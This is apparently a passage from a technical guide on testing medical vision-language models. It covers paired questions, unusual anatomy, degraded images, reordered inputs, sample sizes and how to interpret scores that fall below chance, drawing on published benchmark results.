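Results for some newer models come from a different benchmark. In *Med-R2*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2-thinking, MedGemma and the Hulu-Med family of medical models, on CT and MRI scans. Despite the shared surnames, this is not the team that attacked medical image classifiers in 2019. The 2026 benchmark has 110,406 questions, many of them asked in helpful, neutral and misleading versions. Nearly every model did best on the helpful versions and worst on the misleading ones, and the researchers conclude that models follow cues in the question instead of the evidence in the image.

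The example questions suggest a simpler explanation for much of this, which is that models may tend to answer "yes". To test whether a model can find an organ, the helpful version asks whether the duodenum is the green area (correct answer "yes"), and the misleading version asks whether it is the blue area (correct answer "no"). For questions about image noise, the paper lists the same wordings for both versions, such as whether the left image is the noisy one. These misleading questions contain no false hint beyond the question itself. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on the helpful versions and 0% on the misleading ones.

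Med-R2 can therefore serve as a paired test, although it reports no pair accuracy. The benchmark has equal numbers of helpful and misleading questions. Suppose a tester matches each helpful question with a misleading one. If h and m are the model's accuracies on the two versions, its pair accuracy P must satisfy

$$\max(0,\;h+m-1)\;\le\;P\;\le\;\min(h,\,m)$$

A model can't get more pairs right than it gets right on the version it does worse on, which sets the upper limit. If its accuracies on the two versions add up to more than 100%, the amount above 100% is the lowest share of pairs it can get right. The table applies these limits to questions about whether a marked area of a scan contains a lesion. Random guessing would get 25% of these yes/no pairs right.

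| Model | Helpful version | Misleading version | Possible pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med-14B | 96.1% | 65.7% | 61.8–65.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.3% | 35.7% | 12.0–35.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 88.4% | 27.1% | 15.5–27.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 45.2% | 22.9% | 0–22.9% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 90.7% | 12.4% | 3.1–12.4% |

Hulu-Med-14B, a medical model from 2025, clearly beats chance on this task. MedGemma-4B and Janus-Pro-7B do not, and GPT-5.2-thinking can be at most about 2 points above chance. Newer models can fail this paired test about disease and still pass one about image quality. GPT-5.2-thinking, for example, scored 90.2% and 75.0% on the much easier task of telling which of two images has added noise, so its pair accuracy there must be at least 65.2%.

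MedGemma-4B scored below 50% on both versions of the lesion question. A habit of saying "yes" would have raised one of its scores, so that habit cannot explain both scores by itself. The model may have given answers that the scoring script could not parse.

Some of Med-R2's misleading questions contain a false hint. When the model has to choose which coloured box contains a lesion, one version of the example question adds that the answer "seems to be blue". GPT-5.2-thinking scored 34.1% on the helpful version of this task and 30.2% on the misleading one. Guessing among three boxes, as in the example, would give 33%, so the model had almost no accuracy above chance to lose, and the small drop isn't evidence that it resists hints. Hulu-Med-14B, which could do the task fairly well, fell from 68.9% to 48.9%.

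Ma and colleagues also trained a Hulu-Med model on data from their own benchmark. Its accuracy on the misleading lesion questions rose from 43.5% to 92.5%, and on the helpful ones from 77.3% to 92.7%. The bias towards "yes" almost disappeared on that task. But accuracy on misleading questions about the location of organs barely changed (63.4% before and 63.3% after). The test questions used the same templates as the training questions, so the model may have learned the question format as well as the medical content. Before relying on a high paired score, a buyer should ask whether the developer trained the model on similar pairs.

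### How to build a paired test

The choice of pair depends on the suspected fault. Asking two questions about the same image will reveal a model that tends to agree with whatever the user suggests, while asking the same question about two images will reveal one that relies on the wording. A model can pass one test and fail the other, so a thorough tester will use both.

Models can also be tested on the same questions with and without the image. *JMed48k* (2026), a test built from Japanese licensing examinations, reports this comparison for 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model scores about as well without the image, its score is a poor measure of how well it reads scans.

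The false finding in a paired question should be plausible, because a model can easily reject a random condition that is rare in the organ shown. A clinician should choose a condition that doctors confuse with the true finding and confirm from the image that the false one is absent. If the tester selects images because an encoder confuses them, as in MediConfusion, a second set of pairs drawn at random from the hospital's own scans will show how well the model performs on ordinary cases.

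The tester should ask each question in a new conversation. Otherwise the model's answer to the first half of the pair remains in the context, and the model may infer that the two answers have to differ. For multiple-choice questions, the tester should also ask again with the options swapped, because a model that always picks option A will appear unable to tell the images apart.

A paired test needs about 600 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with a true pair accuracy of 30% from a guesser at 25%. That is more than three times as many pairs as MediConfusion has. As with repeated attacks on one image, several pairs built from the same image provide less information than the same number of pairs from different patients.

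Testers should report the number of pairs with both answers right, one right and neither right, and list refusals and unreadable answers separately. In an invented test of 600 yes/no pairs, a model gets both answers right in 120, one right in 450 and neither right in 30, with no refusals. Its pair accuracy is 20%, below chance, but its individual accuracy is 57.5%. If the right answers in each pair are "yes" and "no", the model gave the same answer to both questions in the 450 pairs where it got one right, a same-answer rate of 75%. The tester can then count how many of those answers were "yes", because a model that nearly always said "yes" would raise false alarms, while one that nearly always said "no" would miss disease.

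Finally, two or three clinicians should answer a sample of the same pairs under the same conditions, seeing one image at a time. If they also fail many pairs, the questions are ambiguous or the images don't contain enough information, and a low score should not count against the model.

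## Testing with unusual anatomy and degraded images

Hospitals regularly scan patients who have unusual anatomy or who move in the scanner. The resulting images belong in a testing programme even though no attacker is involved, because they reach the model in ordinary practice. A hospital can also estimate how often they occur, which it can't do for attacks that nobody has yet recorded.

Horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys join at their lower ends, occurs in about 1 in 500 people, and situs inversus, in which the organs are mirrored from their usual arrangement, occurs in about 1 in 10,000, according to figures cited by Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*. Motion artefacts, the blurring and ghost images that movement causes, are much more common. They appeared in 57 of 775 scans (7.4%) in *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI* and in 68% of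 rapid head scans in *Clinical Impact of Ultrafast Cranial MRI Implementation in Children Under Six Years*.

A tester can multiply these frequencies by failure rates to estimate how many errors each weakness causes. Suppose a model misdescribes 96% of horseshoe kidneys and loses 8 percentage points of accuracy on scans with motion artefacts. Among 10,000 abdominal scans, it would get about 19 of the 20 horseshoe kidneys wrong. Among 10,000 stroke scans, 740 would have motion artefacts, and the model would make about 59 extra errors. Motion artefacts would cause more errors because they are more common, although each misdescribed horseshoe kidney may lead to more harm if a surgeon operates without knowing about it.

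### Unusual anatomy

Mayer and colleagues built AdversarialAnatomyBench from 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 comparable images of typical anatomy. The images include X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, and photographs. Each of the 34 questions has one right answer for almost everybody and a different one for patients with the unusual anatomy. One question is which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. A model that ignored the image and gave the textbook answer would score 100% on the typical images and 0% on the unusual ones.

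The latest version of the paper covers 25 models, which averaged 71% accuracy on typical images and 28% on unusual ones. Three medical students with little radiology experience answered the same questions. The bias rate is the share of unusual images for which the answer fits typical anatomy.

| | Typical images | Unusual images | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
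| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 42.9% | 11.1% | 36.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash almost matched the students on typical anatomy but got only a quarter of the unusual images right, so a high score on ordinary patients does not show how well a model will do on unusual ones. A small gap between the two scores can also be misleading, as with Gemma 3 4B, which did badly on both sets. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, has the lowest bias rate despite having the lowest accuracy, because most of its wrong answers did not fit typical anatomy.

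For most of the other models, the most common mistake was to give the answer that fits typical anatomy. This accounted for about 88% of GPT-5's errors on unusual images. When the image showed a horseshoe kidney or a pancake kidney (another kind of fused kidney), models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. When a hand or foot had extra digits, they counted five in 74% of cases. The students' errors also tended to fit typical anatomy but were far less frequent.

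Larger models did no better. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy on unusual images was 25.0% with 2 billion parameters and 25.9% with 235 billion. Changing how long GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason moved their accuracy by only 1 to 4 points, in no consistent direction. A prompt that warned of rare cases and non-standard anatomy raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for seven of eight models, but lowered it by 6 points for GLM-4.5V. When models could answer "unsure", they did so for 2.5% of the unusual images and 3.1% of the typical ones.

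A more specific warning can sharply reduce accuracy on typical images. Mayer and colleagues told models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy and named the answer that would follow if it did. GPT-5's accuracy on unusual images rose from 44% to 95%, but the prompt had given it the right answer. On typical images, where the suggested answer was wrong, its accuracy fell from 80% to 42%.

In a smaller test, models made clinical decisions, such as using the number of babies on an ultrasound scan to decide whether one neonatal team is enough for a delivery. GPT-5 got 31 of 35 unusual cases right but only 8 of 35 typical ones. Models tended to choose the more cautious option, which was right for the unusual patients and wrong for the others. Always choosing the more cautious option would have scored 35 out of 70, compared with GPT-5's 39. A hospital that tested only unusual cases would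 have concluded that GPT-5 handled them well.

The benchmark is too small to show how often a model fails on a particular variant, because 15 of the 34 questions have only one unusual image. The paper's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 on unusual images, 38% to 50%, is also too narrow for predicting results on new patients, because the researchers resampled images within each question, and a question with one image gives the same result every time. A simple calculation from 44 right answers in 100 gives about 35% to 54%. The difference between typical and unusual images is far too large for the wider interval to change the conclusion.

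The general models in the study date from 2025, and there appear to be no published scores on this benchmark for their successors.

### Noise, blur and movement

A model should be able to interpret a degraded image if a radiologist can still read it, and should flag the image as unreadable if nobody can.

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested both abilities. They used 200 images each from brain MRI, chest X-ray and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which scans the retina. Half the patients were healthy. They added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation, either weakly, leaving the image readable, or strongly enough that they considered it unreadable.

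Weak artefacts reduced average accuracy by 3% on MRI, 9% on OCT and 10% on chest X-rays. These are relative changes from clean accuracies of only 60% to 65%, so the drops were roughly 2 to 6 percentage points. Some individual losses were much larger. Noise lowered BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 76% to 47%, about what guessing between "healthy" and "diseased" would give.

Models flagged only 12% to 19% of the images with strong artefacts, depending on the type of scan. The rate also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of MRI images with a strong artefact when it could answer freely, but 5% when it had to give a category. If a test allows only "normal" or "diseased" as answers, a model has no correct option for an unreadable scan.

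Some weak artefacts appeared to help. Uneven brightness raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MRI by a relative 9%, possibly because GPT-4o refused fewer questions, and Cheng and colleagues counted refusals as errors. They also tested retinal photographs that were already of poor quality. MedGemma's accuracy was a relative 41% lower on these than on good photographs, but the two sets showed different patients, so some of the difference may come from harder cases in the poor set.

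*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tests 40 models on the largest of these benchmarks, which has 24,894 questions and covers 18 kinds of degradation. Three radiologists chose two strengths for each degradation, one that left the diagnostic features intact and one that made diagnosis difficult but possible. Cui and colleagues instead set the strength using a computed measure of similarity to the original image. This takes less work, but slight blurring can hide a hairline fracture, while a large change in brightness can leave it visible.

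Across the 40 models, degradation lowered average accuracy by 3.0 points, to 36.6%. Even if the whole loss came from the more degraded half of the images, accuracy on that half would have fallen by only about 6 points. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the effect on the average model when they write of a "catastrophic collapse" at the greater strength.

Rankings on this benchmark depend on how the scores are weighted. Qwen3-VL-235B scores higher than GPT-5 when results are averaged across types of degradation (70.0% vs. 67.5%), but lower when six clinical skills count equally (43.8% vs. 64.5%).

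Liu and colleagues also put questions to the models ten times to see how consistent the answers were. If a question has K options and the model chooses option i in a share pᵢ of its answers, their confidence score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

Ten identical answers give a confidence score of 1. With four options, nine identical answers and one different answer give 0.77. The researchers subtract accuracy from average confidence and treat a positive result as overconfidence. This gap grew as image quality fell, because models kept repeating their answers while more of those answers became wrong. The size of the gap on any one set of images is harder to interpret, because the confidence score is not a probability. A model that answered every question correctly nine times in ten would have 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.77, so it would count as underconfident.

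A model may still answer questions about badly degraded images even when it can choose "don't know". In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) gave MedGemma that option and selected images it had read correctly and confidently. They added noise or blur until its share of confident, correct answers fell to the accuracy of always giving the same answer. At that point, MedGemma still gave a diagnosis or a yes/no answer for between 16% and 100% of the images, depending on the dataset and the type of degradation. Some of these answers were right, so these percentages are not error rates. The option can also make a model useless, as it did with Ovis, a general model that chose "don't know" for more than 98% of the clean images in two of the three datasets.

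Robustness on one task doesn't necessarily carry over to another. In Cui and colleagues' tests, MedGemma held up well on VQA when images were degraded. After they fine-tuned it to draw a box around a named structure, image degradation cut its accuracy on that task from 65.4% to 22.3%.

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2026) introduced MediMeta-C, a benchmark for image-text matching models, in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*. They tested five medical models and found severe losses in performance. MediMeta-C includes seven kinds of corruption, such as motion blur, noise and pixelation, at five levels of severity, according to *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026).

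### Reordered slices and answer labels

A diagnosis should not depend on whether software sends a scan's slices from top to bottom or bottom to top. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested this on brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had metastases from cancers elsewhere. Pathology reports confirmed every diagnosis. The models had to choose between the two diagnoses or answer "unsure".

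The researchers reversed the order of the slices or swapped the order of the two diagnoses in the prompt. In a separate test, they removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. They used T1-weighted MRI scans with contrast dye and T2-weighted MRI scans.

| Model and scan | Accuracy | Answer changed, slices reversed | Answer changed, labels swapped | Still gave a diagnosis, tumour slices removed |
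|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, T1 | 72.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.4, T2 | 52.2% | 14.4% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T1 | 80.0% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T2 | 63.3% | 21.1% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T1 | 60.0% | 7.8% | 14.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T2 | 45.6% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 1.1% |
| MedGemma-27B, T1 | 63.6% | 23.9% | 59.1% | 76.1% |
| MedGemma-27B, T2 | 47.8% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 27.8% |

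Swapping the labels changed more than half of MedGemma's answers. On T2 scans, it had diagnosed 43 patients correctly, and 24 of those answers became wrong or "unsure". GPT-5.4 was more stable. Reversing the slices changed 13 of its T2 answers, ten of them from wrong to right. Its accuracy on those scans was close to 50%, so many of its original answers may have been little better than guesses.

Khoramfar and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. They do not appear to report how many answers change when a model receives the same input twice. Ordinary variation between runs might explain GPT-5.4's rate of 5.6%, which represents five patients, but it is very unlikely to explain MedGemma's rates.

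A neuroradiologist reviewed 30 of the scans without tumour slices and judged that none contained enough information for a diagnosis. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 explicitly to answer "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient, it still diagnosed 20.0% of these reduced T1 scans.

Vision-language models are also sensitive to answer order in mammography. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that shuffling the options changed 40% to 99% of answers. The highest figure, for a Qwen model, is only partly an effect of order, because the shuffled version also added a "none of the above" or filler option, and many of the model's answers moved to it.

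Some models are less sensitive to answer order. *MedJev* (2026) describes a model that scores each candidate answer, and the model's average accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.1% when the order changed. But changes to individual answers can cancel out in the average, so a tester should also count how many answers changed.

### Assembling a local test set

In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies call it essential to test a model on local data and with the systems the hospital uses. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, adds that the developer must not have used the test data to build the model.

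To find unusual anatomy, a tester can search old radiology reports for the names of variants. At a rate of 1 in 500, finding 50 horseshoe kidneys would take about 25,000 patients. Finding 50 cases of situs inversus would take about 500,000, so hospitals may need to pool their cases. This search finds only variants that a radiologist noticed and mentioned, so obvious cases will be overrepresented.

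A test set should pair each unusual image with a typical one from a similar patient and scanner. It should also include questions that have no usual answer, such as which side a lesion is on. *Do Medical Vision Models Reason About Anatomy?* (2026) recommends such questions after finding that good scores on questions with the same answer in most patients collapsed on data from other sources.

Repeated scans are a good source of degraded images. In the stroke study, staff repeated at least one series of images in 96 of 775 examinations (12.4%). When they did so because the patient moved, the archive may hold both a spoiled image and a good one of the same patient, taken minutes apart. *Movement-related artefacts (MR-ART) dataset* describes a public collection of matched brain scans with and without motion. Simulated artefacts can supply examples missing from these sources, if radiologists check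 which images are still readable.

At least two radiologists should sort the images into readable and unreadable, because judgements of quality vary. In the stroke study, the share of scans reported to have motion artefacts ranged from 11% to 25% between readers. The tester should score the model on accuracy for readable images and on whether it declines to answer for unreadable ones. The tester can also reverse the slices or reorder the answer options for the readable images, then compare how many answers change with how many change when the model is rerun on identical input.

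Pathology departments need a different mix of test cases. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a paper on prostate biopsies, recommends including slides with many artefacts and slides showing harmless conditions that resemble cancer. It also advises laboratories to set the pass mark before testing and to repeat the test after significant changes to staining, scanners or software.

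### How many cases the test needs

The number of cases needed depends on what the hospital wants to find out. The figures for detecting a loss are based on an assumed fall in accuracy from 80% to 72% and an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Aim | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Measure accuracy to within 10 points either way | About 100 |
| Measure accuracy to within 5 points either way | About 385 |
| Show that a failure affects fewer than 5% of cases | 59, with no failures among them |
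| Detect an 8-point loss, using a good and a degraded image of each patient | About 195 patients |
| Detect an 8-point loss, using different patients for good and degraded images | About 450 patients in each group |

Using the same patients greatly reduces the number of cases needed because only changed answers count. The figure of 195 applies if degradation turns 12% of answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. If more answers change in both directions, detecting the same net loss takes more patients.

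The same method can compare two models. Among Khoramfar and colleagues' 90 patients, reversing the slices of T2 scans changed only MedGemma's answer for 36 and only GPT-5.4's answer for five. If the two models were equally stable, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a million times. Ninety patients were therefore enough for this comparison, but they would be too few to detect a difference of two or three points.

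These numbers apply to each result the hospital wants to report separately. A set of 100 unusual images with five of each of 20 variants is enough for an overall score, but not for a claim about a single variant such as horseshoe kidneys. Several slices from one patient count as one case.

The number of cases should allow for chance variation and missing data. *Performance of an AI-powered visualization software platform for precision surgery* aimed to show that radiologists approved more than 65% of the software's outlines. The expected true rate was at least 75%. The calculated sample size was 88 cases, and the study collected 100 in case some reviews were missing. With 88 cases, software with a true rate of exactly 75% would pass only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 140 cases.

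## Finding out why a score is below chance

A score below chance can come from the model, the scoring rule, the choice of questions or bad luck. A tester should check the arithmetic before looking for a fault in the model, because the scores in a paired test constrain one another.

### How the paired scores fit together

Take one question with two answer options, asked about two images with opposite right answers. If the model gives the same answer twice, exactly one of its answers is right. If it gives different answers, they are either both right or both wrong. Individual accuracy A is therefore the pair accuracy P plus half the same-answer rate S, which gives

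$$P = A - \frac{S}{2}$$

Random guessing scores 50 − 25 = 25%, and a model that always gives one answer scores 50 − 50 = 0%. GPT-4o's results on MediConfusion fit the formula exactly: 56.25 − 37.5 = 18.75%.

The formula is only approximate when some answers are unusable, because Sepehri and colleagues leave the affected pairs out of the same-answer rate. For o1, it gives 21.5% instead of the reported 21.6%. Larger gaps suggest a mistake. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the individual accuracy and same-answer rate give a pair accuracy of 28.41%, but the paper reports 29.55%. Med-Flamingo's scores give a same-answer rate of 94.9%, but the paper reports 98.30%, which is impossible. The paper lists 94.89% for the model under a different scoring method, so the two entries are probably swapped.

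Pair accuracy depends on both how often the model changes its answer between the images and how often it is right when it does. The table separates these factors, using counts calculated from the published percentages. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the counts use the implied 28.41%.

| Model | Pairs answered differently | Both answers right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 | 50 | 86% |
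| o1 | 47 | 38 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 33 | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73 | 35 | 48% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| LLaVA-Med | 5 | 2 | 40% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have almost the same pair accuracy but different faults. A coin would match GPT-4o's 33 out of 44 only about six times in 10,000, so GPT-4o could clearly see some of the differences. Gemini 1.5 Pro changed its answer more often but was right only about half the time, as a coin would be. (Its published scores miss the formula by two points, so its share is approximate.)

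GPT-4o could detect a difference between two images and still give the same answer for both. Suppose a model chooses option A whenever u + v is positive, where u depends on the wording of the question and v on the image. To get both images right, v must be above −u for the image where A is correct and below −u for the other. If the wording strongly favours A, u + v stays positive for both images, even when v is higher for the image where A is correct. A tester with access to the model's answer probabilities can check for this by counting the pairs in which the probability of A is higher for the image where A is correct.

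Pair accuracy can also rise without any improvement on single images. Patel and Patel's procedure raised GPT-4o's pair accuracy by nine points, but the model's individual accuracy fell from 56.25% to 55.11%. The gain came from a 26-point drop in the model's same-answer rate.

### Ruling out luck and a wrong baseline

On MediConfusion, random guessing would score between 18.6% and 31.4% about 95% of the time. It would score as low as o1 (21.59%) about one time in six, so o1 is not clearly below chance. It would score as low as GPT-4o (18.75%) about three times in 100, which is weak evidence that GPT-4o is below chance, given that the benchmark covers 13 models. Luck can't explain LLaVA-Med's score, because it got only two pairs right and guessing would get 44 right on average.

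ProbMed's random-guessing baseline for positions is doubtful. Yan and colleagues put random guessing at 25% for the type of scan and the organ, where each image has one pair of questions, but at 36.48% for positions. Images with only one position question would raise the baseline, but the paper's question counts include no such images. Abnormal images have two questions for every position and healthy images have none, so someone who guesses each answer separately gets an image with k positions right with probability (1/4)ᵏ, which is never more than 25%.

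The published figure fits a different rule, in which one coin toss decides each pair and the probability is (1/2)ᵏ. The position baseline for brain X-rays is 47.08%, close to the 50% that this rule gives when nearly every image has one position. If the average of (1/2)ᵏ is 36.48%, the average of (1/4)ᵏ must be between 13% and 18%. GPT-4o (24.06%) and GPT-4V (22.40%) are above that range, Gemini Pro (17.54%) is within it, and the other nine models are below it.

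The baseline for conditions is more complicated to calculate because about 1,126 healthy images do have a single question. The same method gives roughly 18% to 22%, compared with the published 35.67%. GPT-4V scored 35.19%, GPT-4o 29.30% and Gemini Pro 27.93%, so the claim that these leading 2024 models did worse than random on conditions depends on a baseline that doesn't match the test. Their scores are still poor, and most of the open models still did worse than random on positions.

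A rough calculation also shows how much of a fall in accuracy comes from requiring both answers in a pair to be correct. If a model's errors on the two questions are independent, its pair accuracy is the square of its individual accuracy. GPT-4o answered 76.31% of single ProbMed questions correctly, and 0.7631² is 58%, close to the 55.60% it scored on pairs. The stricter scoring therefore accounts for about 18 of the 21 points it lost. On MediConfusion, the same calculation gives 32%, but GPT-4o scored 18.75%. The shortfall comes from giving the same answer to both images.

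### Three causes that need different checks

If luck and the baseline don't explain a low score, three causes remain.

| Cause | What the tester does | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers without regard to the image | Removes the image, or swaps in one with the opposite right answer | The answers stay the same |
| An expectation overrides the image | Compares typical and unusual images, and measures the bias rate | The model does well on typical images, and most errors on unusual ones fit typical anatomy |
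| An attack steers the model to wrong answers | Repeats the test on clean images and with random noise of the same size | The score is low only under attack |

More than one of these problems can occur in the same model. A model that ignores the image will also give typical answers about unusual anatomy, so the tester should run the swap test before interpreting a bias rate.

### Removing and swapping the image

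Training can reward a model for ignoring images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares the lowest training loss a model can reach with the image and without it. The gap equals the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{text}})-\mathcal{L}(\theta^{*}) = I(A;V\mid Q)$$

A perfect reading of the image gives 1 bit of information if the answer to a question is "yes" for half the patients, but only 0.29 bits on average if it is "yes" for 95% of them. In the second case, a model that always answers "yes" is already right 95% of the time, so the image can improve its accuracy only slightly. For 46.1% of the questions in the paper's ten domains, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image.

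Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of whether models use the image, in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They kept each yes/no question fixed and replaced the chest X-ray with another patient's. In one version the correct answer stayed the same, and in the other it reversed. They counted how many of the model's originally correct answers changed. A model that uses the image well should rarely change its answer in the first version and nearly always change it in the second.

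The last column of the table is calculated from their results. The original X-ray and its opposite form a pair like those in MediConfusion, so a model's pair accuracy is the share of all 1,852 questions where it first answered correctly and then changed its answer.

| System | Changed, same right answer | Changed, opposite right answer | Implied pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 43% |
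| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 30% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.6% | 15.0% | 6% |
| LLaVA-Med | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three of the five VLMs beat the 25% baseline on ordinary chest X-rays that nobody had selected for being confusing. When the right answer reversed, they still repeated about half of the answers that had been correct. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral Small 4 changed some answers, but about as often when the right answer stayed the same as when it reversed, so its changes depended little on the finding.

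Without the matched labels, a swap test is hard to interpret. *PSF-Med* (2026) swapped in images from other patients and found that MedGemma 27B changed only 15% to 22% of its answers. But if a finding affects one patient in ten, two patients picked at random need different answers only 18% of the time, so a perfect model would also change few answers. The paper also found that MedGemma gave the same answer without the image more than 80% of the time, which is more worrying.

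Removing the image is also an imperfect test, because the result depends on how the model responds without one. Gemma 4 declined all questions about whether a finding was present, while Qwen3-VL kept 64% of its correct answers. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat, Gemma often replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". All three VLMs that used the image answered "no" to every question they answered about the cat. A tester who saw only that they kept their correct "no" answers might wrongly conclude that they had ignored the X-rays.

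A model's score without images also depends on its instructions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. Four leading models from 2025 kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and often described images that did not exist. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. A tester who tells the model that the image is missing will therefore underestimate how much of its normal score it can get from the text alone.

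*Mirage* also shows how filtering questions can push a score below chance. The researchers took a microscopy test of 1,042 questions, each with up to five options, and removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 240. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Because of this filter, GPT-5.1 had answered all 240 wrong without the image. If it ignored the image and repeated those answers, it would score zero, although it might do well on the full test. The filtered score is useful for finding out whether the image helps, but 20% is not a fair baseline for it.

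In multiple-choice tests, a model that favors one letter can also score below chance. On four-option questions, a model that always picks B will score below 25% if B is correct less than a quarter of the time. Two small models in *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) scored 21.9% on four-option questions without images, which the paper attributes to a preference for one answer position.

Even a model that responds to swaps may be using the wrong part of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding, which changed 33.5% of MedGemma's correct answers. Covering an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror position in the other half of the chest, changed 15.3%. For Qwen3-VL the figures were 17.5% and 13.5%, so its answers depended only slightly on the marked area. The test is limited because signs of disease can extend beyond one marked box, and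 when a finding had several boxes, the mask covered only one.

### When expectations override the image

A model can respond to swaps and still fail whenever the right answer is unusual. The bias rate measures this, but only for questions with at least three plausible answers. If a question asks whether the heart points left or right, the only wrong answer for a mirrored heart is the typical one, so the bias rate can't distinguish a careless error from one caused by expectation. If a question asks how many fingers are on a six-fingered hand, a model could wrongly answer four, five or seven, so a strong preference for five is evidence of expectation.

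Mayer and colleagues tested whether the models failed to detect the unusual anatomy or detected it but still gave the answer for typical anatomy. They asked two models to draw a box around each structure before counting, and the gap between typical and unusual images remained. They also asked models whether anything in the image was atypical. The models answered yes for most images of both kinds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the anomaly in only 34.1% of the unusual images it flagged. Both results suggest that the models often fail to detect the unusual anatomy.

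But other results from the same study point to the wording of the prompt as a cause. When the prompt suggested an unusual answer, accuracy on the same typical images fell sharply. Typical and unusual images also had similar embeddings, but the researchers had averaged the embeddings over the whole image, which can hide a small local difference, so they do not claim that the information was missing. The most likely explanation is that weak visual evidence and a strong expectation act together. A tester should therefore report the bias rate without treating it as proof that the model detected the right answer.

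### The right floor for a score under attack

Random guessing is a poor baseline for a model under attack. If an attacker makes five attempts on each image and keeps the worst result, random guessing on yes/no questions has a robust accuracy of about 3%, because all five guesses have to be right. Always giving the same answer is a better baseline, because no change to the pixels can alter that answer. On a test where 60% of the right answers are "no", always answering "no" gives a robust accuracy of 60%.

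A model that falls below this floor under an attack gets fewer answers right than answering "no" every time would. Always answering "no" is useless for diagnosis, so the floor is only a minimum. The tester should also calculate balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of diseased and healthy patients that the model classifies correctly. Any constant answer scores 50% on that measure.

In Lotfinia and colleagues' results, LLaVA-Med had an accuracy of 59.7% but a balanced accuracy of 50.0% on questions about whether a finding was present, because "yes" was the more common right answer. Always answering "yes" would score 100% on a subset in which every finding was present. The text-only version of MedGemma 27B scored 91.8% on that subset without receiving any images, beating Gemma 4, which did receive them. High robust accuracy on such a set would not show that a model is robust.

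In a paired test, always giving the same answer scores zero, so that score can't serve as a floor for pair accuracy under attack. A tester who attacks paired images should report both pair and individual accuracy, for the clean pairs as well as the attacked ones. If pair accuracy was already below chance on the clean pairs, the attack didn't cause the problem.

### Faults in the model

Sepehri and colleagues trace some of the confusion to contrastive training, which only requires an encoder to tell apart the images in each batch. If a batch contains a chest X-ray, a brain scan and a microscope slide, the encoder can tell them apart without recording whether a vessel is narrowed or fully blocked. A generative model built on that encoder then cannot recover the detail.

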